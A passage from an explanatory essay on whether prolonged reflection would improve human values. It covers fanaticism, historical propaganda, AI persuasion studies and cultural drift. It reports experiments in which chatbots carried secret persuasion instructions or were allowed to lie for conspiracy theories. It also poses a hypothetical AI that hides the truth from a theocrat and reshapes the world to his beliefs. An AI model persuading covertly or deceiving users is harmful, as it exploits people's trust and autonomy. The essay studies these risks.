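This works badly when several groups all want as much as they can get. Two groups that each want to devote the universe to worshipping their own god have very little to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would still be only one in 100 of those competing for the distant galaxies, and some of them will have mistaken values.

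Another problem is extortion, as in Dai's example of someone threatening to cause suffering unless others hand over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. A majority could also ban things that a minority cares about deeply, and if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have good values.

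Trade makes a society less vulnerable to persuasion in one respect. If a persuader converted 90% of people to harmful values, not everything would be lost as long as the other 10% could still bargain for something better. Trade would not help if the persuader converted everyone, because nobody would want to bargain for anything better.

### Values that forbid their own revision

Some people would refuse both to reflect and to trade, a problem David Althaus and colleagues examine in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

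Certainty is the feature of fanaticism that matters most for reflection. Althaus and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi views but would change his mind if the evidence went against them. A real fanatic thinks that doubt itself is wicked. He would see a long reflection as an organised temptation to heresy and, if he had enough power, would try to stop it.

Yudkowsky's proposal might not avoid this problem. Althaus and colleagues imagine that in 2040 a superintelligent AI is working for the leader of a theocratic state who has had thousands of people tortured and killed. The AI has to work out what he would want if he knew more and were more the person he wished to be. If he knew more, he might learn that his religion was false and his life's work a series of atrocities. But the person he wishes to be is more devout, and he has never shown much interest in finding out whether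 he is wrong. An AI that cared about him might decide to spare him the truth and make the world fit his beliefs.

The designers could require the AI to put true beliefs first, whatever its user would prefer. That might well be the best choice, but they would be imposing one of their own values, respect for truth, on people who don't share it.

Few people are fanatics in the full sense, but many don't put truth first. Althaus and colleagues cite surveys in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. About 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. In Pakistan, over 90% of people said religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Most of these people are no danger to anyone, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do after long reflection. But the figures suggest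 that a worldwide reflection would include many people who thought they already had the answer.

Fanatics would also be difficult to trade with. Nazis wanted a world without Jews, so no division of the galaxies could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Some people might also want others to suffer for its own sake. Althaus and colleagues surveyed people in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. Between 11% and 25%, depending on the country, agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever. The same respondents said, in separate questions, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves to. The samples were not representative, and many other participants contradicted themselves, so the true share may be quite different. Someone who regarded such punishment as a sacred duty would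 probably refuse to give it up in a trade.

### What defenders of reflection can answer

Ord's plan doesn't require everyone to agree. He argues that even if complete certainty and consensus in ethics are out of reach, people could work out how much of each would be enough. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, he added that people don't need to discover the nature of goodness now and only need to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst. He also pointed out how quickly moral views can change. In the 1950s, hardly anyone thought of the environment or the treatment of animals as ethical questions, but schools now teach children about both.

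Defenders can also accept that reflection might lead people to different values but deny that this makes reflection harmful. Two people who reflect carefully and end up disagreeing may each have given up values that were harmful by their own standards. They might then come into conflict, and trade might not resolve it, but neither has been argued into values they would reject. This answer works better under anti-realism, because under realism at least one of them may be wrong.

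MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should mostly act as though convergence is possible. If people's values never converge, a person who wants a very good future by their own standards can do little except seek power. Even someone who increased their share of the world's power a hundredfold, from a billionth to a ten-millionth, would gain only a tiny fraction of what total control would bring. If convergence is possible, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a career spent on improving the future could achieve more than that. This argument is about where effort does the most good, and it doesn't make convergence more likely.

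Part of the reply to the worry about fanaticism is that fanatics are at a disadvantage. They control a small fraction of the world economy, they drive away talented people, and if they insist that their AIs share their dogmas, they may lose to rivals whose AIs look for the truth. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also pointed out that not every tyrant is a fanatic. Someone who only wants to conquer could in principle still reflect, compromise and trade.

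In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the same essay, one reader argued that an emphasis on reason corrects itself, because people should be able to refute wrong ideas rationally. Another objected that confident liberal societies have done terrible things in the name of reason and freedom, citing Western support for the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. One of the essay's writers replied that free presses, courts and elections let liberal societies recognise such crimes, and that the United States eventually declassified the records. This is a fair defence of openness, but the correction came decades after the killing.

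A society could also hear every view without acting on every conclusion. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a worldwide reflection could include people of all views while ruling out certain results in advance, and could settle questions a few at a time so that no single decision was final. A rule against torture, for example, could stay in force however persuasive the case for torture seemed. But someone would have to choose those rules before the reflection, and argument could not then correct any mistakes in them. Having fewer rules would reduce that risk but would let a persuader change more.

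## How far persuasion has changed what people value

Such rules matter only if a persuader could change a great deal without them. Researchers have measured persuasion in many settings but seldom its effect on values, because it is much harder to find out what people ultimately care about than whether they support a tax. Most studies measure policy opinions, factual beliefs or behaviour. A few ask questions that come close to values, such as who should have equal rights.

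### Children schooled under the Nazis

The best evidence that a regime can change values comes from Germany. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born in different decades, with a sample of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Some of the seven survey questions about Jews were about supposed facts, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Others were closer to values, such as whether Jews living in Germany should have the same rights as other Germans.

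Nazi schools taught the importance of race in every subject, not only in biology. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth counted survey respondents as committed antisemites if they gave very hostile answers to all three of the questions asked only about Jews. About 10% of those born in the 1930s met this test, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s and almost three times the share among those born after 1950.

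The oldest people in this group were about 15 when the regime fell, and the surveys took place half a century later. Few attempts at persuasion have had effects that were still detectable after so long. But about 90% of the group were not committed antisemites, and their average answer was only 0.35 points more hostile than other people's on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of them may have been committed antisemites in 1945 and changed their views later, so the surveys can't show how well the indoctrination had worked at its height.

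Nazi schooling had the most effect where antisemitism was already common. Voigtländer and Voth compared the later survey answers with each place's vote share for several small anti-Jewish parties that ran for parliament between 1890 and 1912. They estimated that being born in the 1930s made someone about 4 percentage points more likely to be a committed antisemite in places where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more likely where they had won 10%. The schooling therefore also seems to have created some prejudice in places that had shown little sign of it.

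The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic people who grew up there in the 1930s were than other generations. Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth groups probably mattered more than broadcasts and films. Every German child had Nazi schooling, so nobody can compare towns with and without it. The children of the 1930s also lived through a war, which may have affected them in other ways.

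Radio did influence adults. The economist Maja Adena and colleagues compared German districts with better and worse reception. Before 1933, political news on the radio was slanted against the Nazis, and the party gained fewer votes where reception was better. Within five weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor, the effect had reversed. Later broadcasts made people more likely to denounce and attack Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but less likely to do so in places without one.

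Adena and colleagues measured votes and actions. A change of station management can shift votes in five weeks, so such a shift probably doesn't reflect a change in what voters ultimately care about. The backfire somewhat supports Alerus, since it suggests that adults can react against a message that offends values they already hold. But even with this reaction, the government had enough sympathizers to carry out its persecution.

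### New textbooks in China

Few regimes control children's surroundings as thoroughly as the Nazis did. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, studied a milder case. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks for high schools, a few provinces at a time. In each province, one year's intake used the old books for all three years and the next year's intake used the new ones. The government had published the attitudes it wanted the books to encourage, so the researchers could check whether students adopted them.

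A survey of nearly 2,000 students at Peking University found that those who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. The shifts were about 10–20% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general stayed the same, so the students had not simply become more trusting.

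Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopt a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across their questions was 8%. If 50 students in 100 would have held a view anyway, a rate of 8% means that four of the other 50 adopt it. The rate was above 20% for over a quarter of the questions.

The government did not achieve all its aims. It wanted students to care more about the environment, but if anything they cared slightly less, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Their sense of national identity did not change by a statistically significant amount. They bought fewer stocks and bonds, which fits their new scepticism about markets, but they were not significantly more active in politics.

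The effects also appeared in students who had left school earlier, some of them almost four years before the survey. The students had internet access, attended a fairly liberal university and knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught. So a government can shift young people's views without controlling everything they see and hear. But many of the views that shifted, such as how common bribery is, are beliefs about facts. The attitudes that the teaching didn't shift, toward nature and national identity, were arguably closer to values.

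### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, a radio station called RTLM urged Rwanda's Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Hills block radio signals in some Rwandan villages but not others, more or less at random. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this to compare how many people were later prosecuted for taking part in the violence in villages with better and worse reception. He attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Another station, which had not called for genocide, had no such effect.

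Much of RTLM's influence was indirect. The station added about 6,000 people to the militias in villages that could receive its broadcasts, and another 16,000 through its effect on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that these broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

The estimate measures behaviour, which can change without a change in values. The station told listeners that the government wanted the killing, would not punish it and would let them take their victims' property. Someone might have joined in out of greed or fear without hating Tutsis any more than before. The estimate relies on where people could receive the station, because nobody recorded who listened. If it is roughly right, the broadcasts account for only a tenth of the participation, although radio was most people's only source of news. They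 seem to have had more effect in villages where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a smaller minority.

In Germany and Rwanda, the clearest cases of harmful mass persuasion, hostility to the minority was much older than the campaigns against it. These cases therefore do not show a persuader giving a population values that were foreign to it. The campaigns still mattered a great deal, because a modest increase in the number of people willing to take part can be disastrous when a government is organizing murder.

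### Religious conversion

Conversion can change what someone lives for, which none of the campaigns above clearly did. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity grew by about 40% a decade, from perhaps 1,000 believers in AD 40 to about 34 million in 350. That is only about 3.4% a year, a rate a congregation of 30 could match by adding one person annually. Some of those new members would have been the children of existing members rather than converts.

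Stark thought people became Christians largely through personal ties. Someone whose friends and relatives had converted was much more likely to follow them than a stranger who had heard a good sermon. The figures are rough because nobody counted Christians at the time and the starting number is a guess. They also describe membership, and some members' values may have changed very little. Still, Christianity's growth looks nothing like the spread of an idea that wins over most people who consider it. A movement can transform a society by persuading a few people at a time if its members stay, raise their children in the faith and keep making friends.

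### Why most attempts fail

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most people think. If speakers could easily get listeners to believe whatever suited the speakers, listeners would have done better to stop listening, and communication could not have evolved. Mercier thinks people evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe, to consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and to judge the arguments. They make mistakes, but more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. On this view, propaganda mostly repeats what people already think or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do.

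Election campaigns fit this view well. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact with American voters. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Contact long before an election sometimes worked, but the effect had faded by election day. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, similarly says that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

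Adults choosing between two familiar parties are an easy case for Mercier's view, because they already have strong opinions and hear from both sides. Children are a harder case, because a six-year-old has few beliefs to check a teacher's claims against and good reason to trust the teacher. Mercier's view also doesn't imply that a better persuader would fail, since people who respond to good arguments should be open to anyone who can supply enough of them.

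### AI against the best human persuaders

AI can now persuade people better than humans can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

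The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversations, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key points in their old conversations, but the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI.

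These AIs seem to win by saying more, whereas the 2012 commenters imagined an AI that wins because it understands exactly how experience shapes the brain. The AIs' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the debaters who had practised.

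The remaining experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21. The larger gifts probably don't reflect a new value, because the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which moves people who already care about children in need. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a change of opinion doesn't guarantee a change in what someone does.

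Most of the effect fades, as follow-up surveys show.

| What people discussed, and with whom | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, with AI (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US presidential candidates, with AI (2025) | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy proposals, with AI (2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| British policy proposals, with humans (2026) | 5–10 months | 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |
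| Giving to charity, with AI or humans (2026) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The British figures for 2025 come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others. The American figure is from Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), which reports on experiments around several elections. AI moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

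In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points out of 100 immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points in the follow-up, typically ten months later. Any effect after ten months is remarkable for one short conversation, but someone who has moved 2 points on a policy proposal has not adopted new values.

### Secret persuasion over weeks

The persuader in the thought experiment could work on people for years without their noticing, so a single conversation is a poor model of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at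 the end.

Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. This is most likely because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so the secret persuader had few chances to argue its case. An open persuader can spend a whole conversation on its case, but outside an experiment people can decline to have it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

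The result is reassuring about slow, hidden campaigns, which looked the most worrying because they provoke no outrage. But it does not show that secrecy itself makes persuasion less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people are less persuaded when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. A hidden persuader would also get many more chances if people consulted it every day about the subject it wanted to influence, such as how to raise their children, than if it had to wait for them to mention economic policy.

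### Whether true claims persuade better

People who trust continued argument rely on it to favour whoever is right. If Mercier is correct that people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, AI should be better at persuading them of truths than of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie.

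The AI could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the conspiracy theories, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People found the AI more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. When people wrote mock social media posts afterwards, those who had heard the case against a theory wrote much more accurate ones, while those who had heard the case for it wrote much as they would have anyway. The truth may therefore spread further after a private conversation, even if lies work as well during it.

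In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 people, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. The share of an AI's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought it had lied to them (r = 0.05).

This counts against Scott Alexander's hope that reasoned debate favours the side that is right, although Alexander was not thinking of debate with an AI instructed to win. Conspiracy theories are much easier to check than moral claims, so this should also worry anyone who expects argument to improve values.

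Persuasive AI can also serve good ends. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes two experiments, on the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. It reports that conversations with an AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points in one of them, and that the effect lasted a month.

### Persuasion outside experiments

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for evidence that campaigns and governments using AI are getting visible results, and finds none. If AI is more persuasive than every human, such results should have appeared by now.

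One explanation is that people must receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Experimenters pay people to receive the message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, with 19,145 people, that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a chatbot only reaches people who want to talk to it, while advertisements also reach people who didn't ask for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

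The first step may soon get easier. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. At present, these conversations may do little by themselves to change people's views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. The danger then depends a lot on who can secretly instruct the models.

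### From opinions to a society's values

None of the AI experiments above measured what people ultimately care about. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI changed people's moral stances, but a moral stance on a particular issue can also depend on factual beliefs. And if AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, there is reason to doubt it would work as well on values. Someone who cares about poor families may change sides on a tax after hearing 37 claims about who would pay it, but it is much less clear what information would make them stop caring about those families.

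A persuader who can't change people's values might change their beliefs instead. Some of the most hostile answers in the German surveys were about what Jews had supposedly done, and RTLM told its listeners that killing Tutsis was self-defence. So a society can be quite easy to lead into atrocities even if its values are fairly secure against argument.

It is also uncertain what repetition would do. Suppose that a conversation moves someone 10 points, and that 40% of their total shift is left when the next conversation takes place a month later. Just after each conversation, the shift would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it could never pass

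10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7.

On these figures, constant repetition has less than twice the effect of a single conversation. But if people lost 60% of the effect every month, almost none would be left after ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14%. Part of the effect may therefore fade very slowly. If each monthly conversation left behind 2 points that never faded, two years of conversations would add up to 48 points. The true result is probably somewhere in between, because people tire of hearing the same case, but these experiments don't show where.

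Experiments on individuals also leave out how people influence each other. Someone who has changed their mind may persuade others, as in Rwanda and the early Church, so a persuader's total effect can be larger than its direct one. But friends can also talk a person out of a new view, and rival persuaders will be trying to sway the same people. An experiment with one AI and no opposition leaves out something that would normally limit the AI's effect.

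Experiments of this kind also can't detect a change that affects everyone, because they compare people who heard a message with people who didn't, and both groups live in the same society. Yet the largest changes in values on record affected whole societies. Australians' acceptance of divorce, for example, grew far more than most persuasion experiments shift opinion, and no single campaign explains it. A society's values can therefore change a great deal even if every attempt to argue an adult out of them fails. Someone who controlled slower influences, such as schools, wealth and the company people keep, could change values more than a brilliant debater could.

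This evidence gives Alerus considerable support on the original question. Adults with settled views, several sources of news and friends who disagree with the persuader do not seem to give up their values because of an argument, even when the best available AI makes it. The commenters have better evidence about children and about existing hostility that a persuader can use. The effects of Nazi schooling were still visible after fifty years, though its teachers were no more persuasive than teachers elsewhere.

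It is hard to judge how much worse AI could make this, because no experiment has tested how years with an AI would affect a child's values, and none should. Two of AI's advantages would matter more over those years than in a debate about tax. First, it could form personal ties on a much larger scale. Stark's Christians could each befriend only so many people, but one AI could be a close companion to millions and always have time to talk. Second, it could tailor its approach to each child, whereas Nazi schools taught everyone the same lessons, which worked much better in some towns than in others.

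## Whether harmful values are corrected when a society need not compete

Children brought up with harmful values might give them up later, as many people schooled by the Nazis may have done. How long a bad value lasts probably depends on how much it harms the society that holds it. In the past, a society with ruinous values could lose a war, go hungry or fall behind its neighbours, and Alerus's argument relies on such failures having removed the worst values. But a rich society whose AI did all its work and defended it from attack might hold such values for centuries without suffering these failures, so its people would have to correct their mistakes without being forced to.

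### Letting AI compete while people think

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who disagrees with Dai about manipulative messages, argued in a 2021 essay that people should want some protection from competition because it pushes them to become whoever can win a fight, rely on whichever AI is available first, and adopt whatever ideologies spread best. He expects competition to speed up as AI systems replace people, and fears that it will derail deliberation, the process of working out what one wants and values, which pushes people towards views they really believe.

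Rivals could agree to stop competing until they had decided what they wanted. But they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage, which Christiano thinks is a lot to ask. He suggests separating competition from deciding what they want instead. Suppose two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have an AI that makes money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob spend years thinking and talking, and then tell their AIs how to use whatever influence they have gained. If the AIs protect them well enough, the competition should hardly affect what Alice and Bob conclude.

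The plan works only if AIs pursue their owners' goals. If the most competitive AIs have their own goals, society will end up pursuing those instead.

Christiano admits that persuasion is hard to fit into the plan, even with loyal AIs. Alice can't deliberate well without hearing from other people, but anything she hears could be part of Bob's effort to win. Bob's AI can write his messages to her, but if her own AI blocks them, she may miss a good argument. Christiano credits Dai with inspiring much of this worry and doesn't expect a clean solution.

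He also thinks competition keeps bad thinking in check. He is often grateful that some foolish norm will probably die out because it puts its followers at a disadvantage, and he finds it a bit scary to imagine a world where everyone just has to wait for those followers to "snap out of it". On balance he still favours the separation, perhaps with some safe kinds of competition kept.

### Whether people reason well without rivals

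Dai replied that people may reason as well as they do only because they have had to compete. Today's standards of evidence and argument came mostly from the European Enlightenment. According to Dai, they spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or those societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Few people may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure, and nobody knows how to keep a society from reasoning worse again when that pressure ends.

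Dai suggested that standards of reasoning can drift the way fashions do. People choose beliefs, like clothes, partly to show what sort of person they are, so the standards can change without any good argument. In the past, some groups may have happened on unusually good standards by luck and then spread them by outcompeting others. Without competition, standards would still change at random, but nothing would favour the better ones. New technology can also disrupt good habits unintentionally, as Dai thinks cable news and social media have done.

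Dai also asked what would happen to people's motives for arguing if AI competed on their behalf. People now think and talk partly to look clever or loyal, which helps them find jobs, allies and partners. Someone who no longer needed to impress anyone might argue more honestly, or might stop caring about being right. But people whose AI earned their living would still want their friends' approval. Competition for status would probably continue, and so would the fashions Dai worries about.

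Christiano doubted that lasting decline is common. He saw little evidence that it would be much worse in a world where everyone was secure and comfortable, a possibility he illustrated with communist China, which may have changed course only because it had failed to solve basic material problems. He pointed out that violence and insecure property seem essential to many of the scenarios in which societies slide back.

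Dai agreed that there was no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get, but saw a severe decline already under way. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the race and sex of whoever made them. Several people close to Dai were sure that someone had stolen the 2020 American election by hacking voting machines. One of them, whom Dai had trusted with a lot of money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was about to get a COVID vaccine. These are only anecdotes, and they come from a society that was still competing hard, so they are at least as strong evidence that competition doesn't keep people sane as they are of what would happen without it.

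Dai and Christiano also estimated how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, for instance by accepting a bad idea and then having their AIs make it permanent. Dai thought it was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the losses from easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones.

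On Christiano's figures, removing competition would destroy about another 5% of the future's potential value, by raising the loss from easy failures from 5% to 10%. He thought the main danger was that people could make a bad view permanent before they had recovered from it. Dai pointed out that the figures imply that nearly everyone eventually recovers from bad ideas, and asked what would make them do so. Dai's own estimate relies on the recent decline being typical of what happens when people lack the right kind of competitive pressure. Neither estimate is much more than a guess, but even Christiano, the more optimistic of the two, thought bad deliberation was about as important a problem as AI alignment and received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much investment.

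Competition can also remove good values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people who care about beauty or preventing suffering may lose out to "locust-like" value systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake. One participant in the discussion guessed that such competition, if unchecked, would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. If that guess and Christiano's were both right, competition would do more harm than good.

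### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that values decay without competition. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, from October 2026, he says that cultures evolve much as species do, and improve only if they vary, if something removes the worse ones, and if conditions don't change too fast for the better ones to win. He thinks all three requirements are less well met than they used to be.

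| | A few centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant | A few world cultures |
| What removed weak cultures | Frequent war, disease and famine | Very little |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | About 20 years |

Evolution still works well for anything a small group can change by itself. If a firm tries a new way of paying its staff and it fails, only that firm suffers. But a rule about marriage works only if most of a society follows it, and people punish those who don't, so hardly anyone can test an alternative. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of Robin Hanson's talks, outlines his view that evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them, which would make the variety between cultures that has disappeared the most important kind.

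In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, published a few days earlier, Hanson concluded that these changes can't explain why values have moved so fast. He now mostly blames people who set out to change those values. A society may need a century to find out whether a new moral norm works, far longer than an inventor needs to find out whether a machine does. When science and business gained prestige by innovating, artists, philosophers and political thinkers began to innovate too, without any comparable way to tell which of their ideas worked.

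Falling fertility is Hanson's main example. By his account, births peaked worldwide in 2016, and population will start to fall in about 30 years, after which innovation will stop. Meanwhile, the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, double in number every 20 years. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would become 8 billion in a little under 300 years. By Stark's estimate, the early Christians grew at almost the same rate. Hanson warns that such groups might not keep democracy, gender equality or open inquiry. He has conceded that this projection is naive, but he still thinks it more likely than any other equally specific one.

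His figure for how much slower correction has become has very weak support. For *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he asked five AI language models how much faster society would correct the habits that reduce fertility if cultural evolution were as healthy as it once was. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a mistake that people once corrected in 50 years would now take 275 to correct. Readers objected that language models tend to accept the premise of a question. One reader asked a model instead how much faster correction had become, and it answered that society could now correct such habits up to a few times faster.

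A simple model shows why the speed of correction still matters. Suppose that in each generation correction removes 10% of the distance between a society's values and the healthiest ones, and that chance then moves the values by about one unit in either direction. In the long run, the typical distance settles at about 2.3 units, or about 5.3 units if correction is 5.5 times slower. With no correction, it grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of time, reaching 10 units after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000.

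Hanson, however, calls values healthy if they help a culture last. He lists the norm against slavery among those that people adopted without waiting for feedback. In *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, he also rejects the idea that moral beliefs gradually approach the truth, and thinks they just keep varying. Yet a society might, on careful reflection, prefer equality to a higher birth rate, even if it shrank as a result. Hanson's theory is therefore more useful for predicting which values will last than for identifying harmful ones.

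### Other explanations of the same trends

People may have fewer children without changing their values. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) argues that modern life has made it easier to have no children and harder to have a third. Two couples who love children equally could have different numbers of them because raising children is harder for one couple. If such differences in difficulty are the main cause of falling fertility, the decline is poor evidence that values are drifting.

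*The infertility epidemic* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on memetics, the study of how ideas spread. It argues that ideas compete with children for people's time and energy. Someone without a family has more time to teach, preach or campaign, so ideas that discourage parenthood can spread well. It objects to calling this drift, because selection is still strong but now favours whatever is good for the idea. It also argues that if too many random changes were the problem, science and technology should have gone wrong too.

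Hanson would presumably answer that moral reformers, unlike scientists, don't get quick feedback. But the memetic account is more worrying if somebody is trying to spread harmful values, because random changes sometimes cancel out, while selection for whatever spreads best pushes in one direction.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that civilisation will collapse. The economist Charles Jones, whose model links innovation to population, wrote that the model's results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and similar institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. AI could also replace the researchers a shrinking population would lack. Hanson partly agrees, and in *Four Culture Fixes* he expects population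 to fall unless human-level AI arrives soon. A society that had already built strong AI might therefore escape the consequences that worry him most, but he thinks AI civilisations would also drift until they found a deeper solution.

The loss of variety is also debatable, since Jackson and Medvedev found national values moving apart. Hanson could reply that national elites have grown more alike even if their publics haven't.

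Societies can also correct a harmful norm without collapsing because of it. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of child labour. Early factories employed many children, people saw the harm, and governments banned the practice once families could manage without the wages. This kind of correction should work at least as well in a rich society, because wealth makes it easier to act, but only for harms that people can see and already care about.

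Hanson is slightly more hopeful in a later post, *Cultural Scope*. He notes that large cultures now dictate fewer parts of life than peasant cultures did, because people and firms can vary so much on their own. He thinks this makes drift "probably less severe", and suggests further reducing the number of things a whole culture has to decide together.

### Whether a civilisation's goals will ever stop changing

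Values might stop drifting if a civilisation deliberately preserved them. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik considers whether that will ever happen. He warns against assuming that recent moral trends will continue. A mammal 50 million years ago that noticed tails getting longer might have expected them to lengthen forever, and people who expect compassion to keep growing because it has grown for a few centuries may be making the same mistake. By default, he expects our descendants' values to differ from ours as much as ours differ from that mammal's.

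One reason to expect change to stop is that agents have a motive to protect their goals. If an arsonist could make a book lover enjoy burning books, the book lover would try hard to prevent it, since their future self would destroy what they now care about. People use marriage vows and company charters to bind their future selves, with mixed success. Digital minds could do this more reliably because they can be copied exactly.

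Tomasik nevertheless leans towards thinking that goals are pretty hard to preserve. A civilisation may have no central record of its goals to protect. Its behaviour may emerge from many agents pushing in different directions, as in an economy, and will change as the mix of agents changes. Digital goals are also easy to edit. Human values have kept a common core partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly. Strong AI might therefore speed up drift in values unless people worked hard to prevent it.

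Self-improvement adds to the difficulty. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has the same small, independent chance p of damaging its goals. The chance that they survive is

(1 − p)^1,000,000,000.

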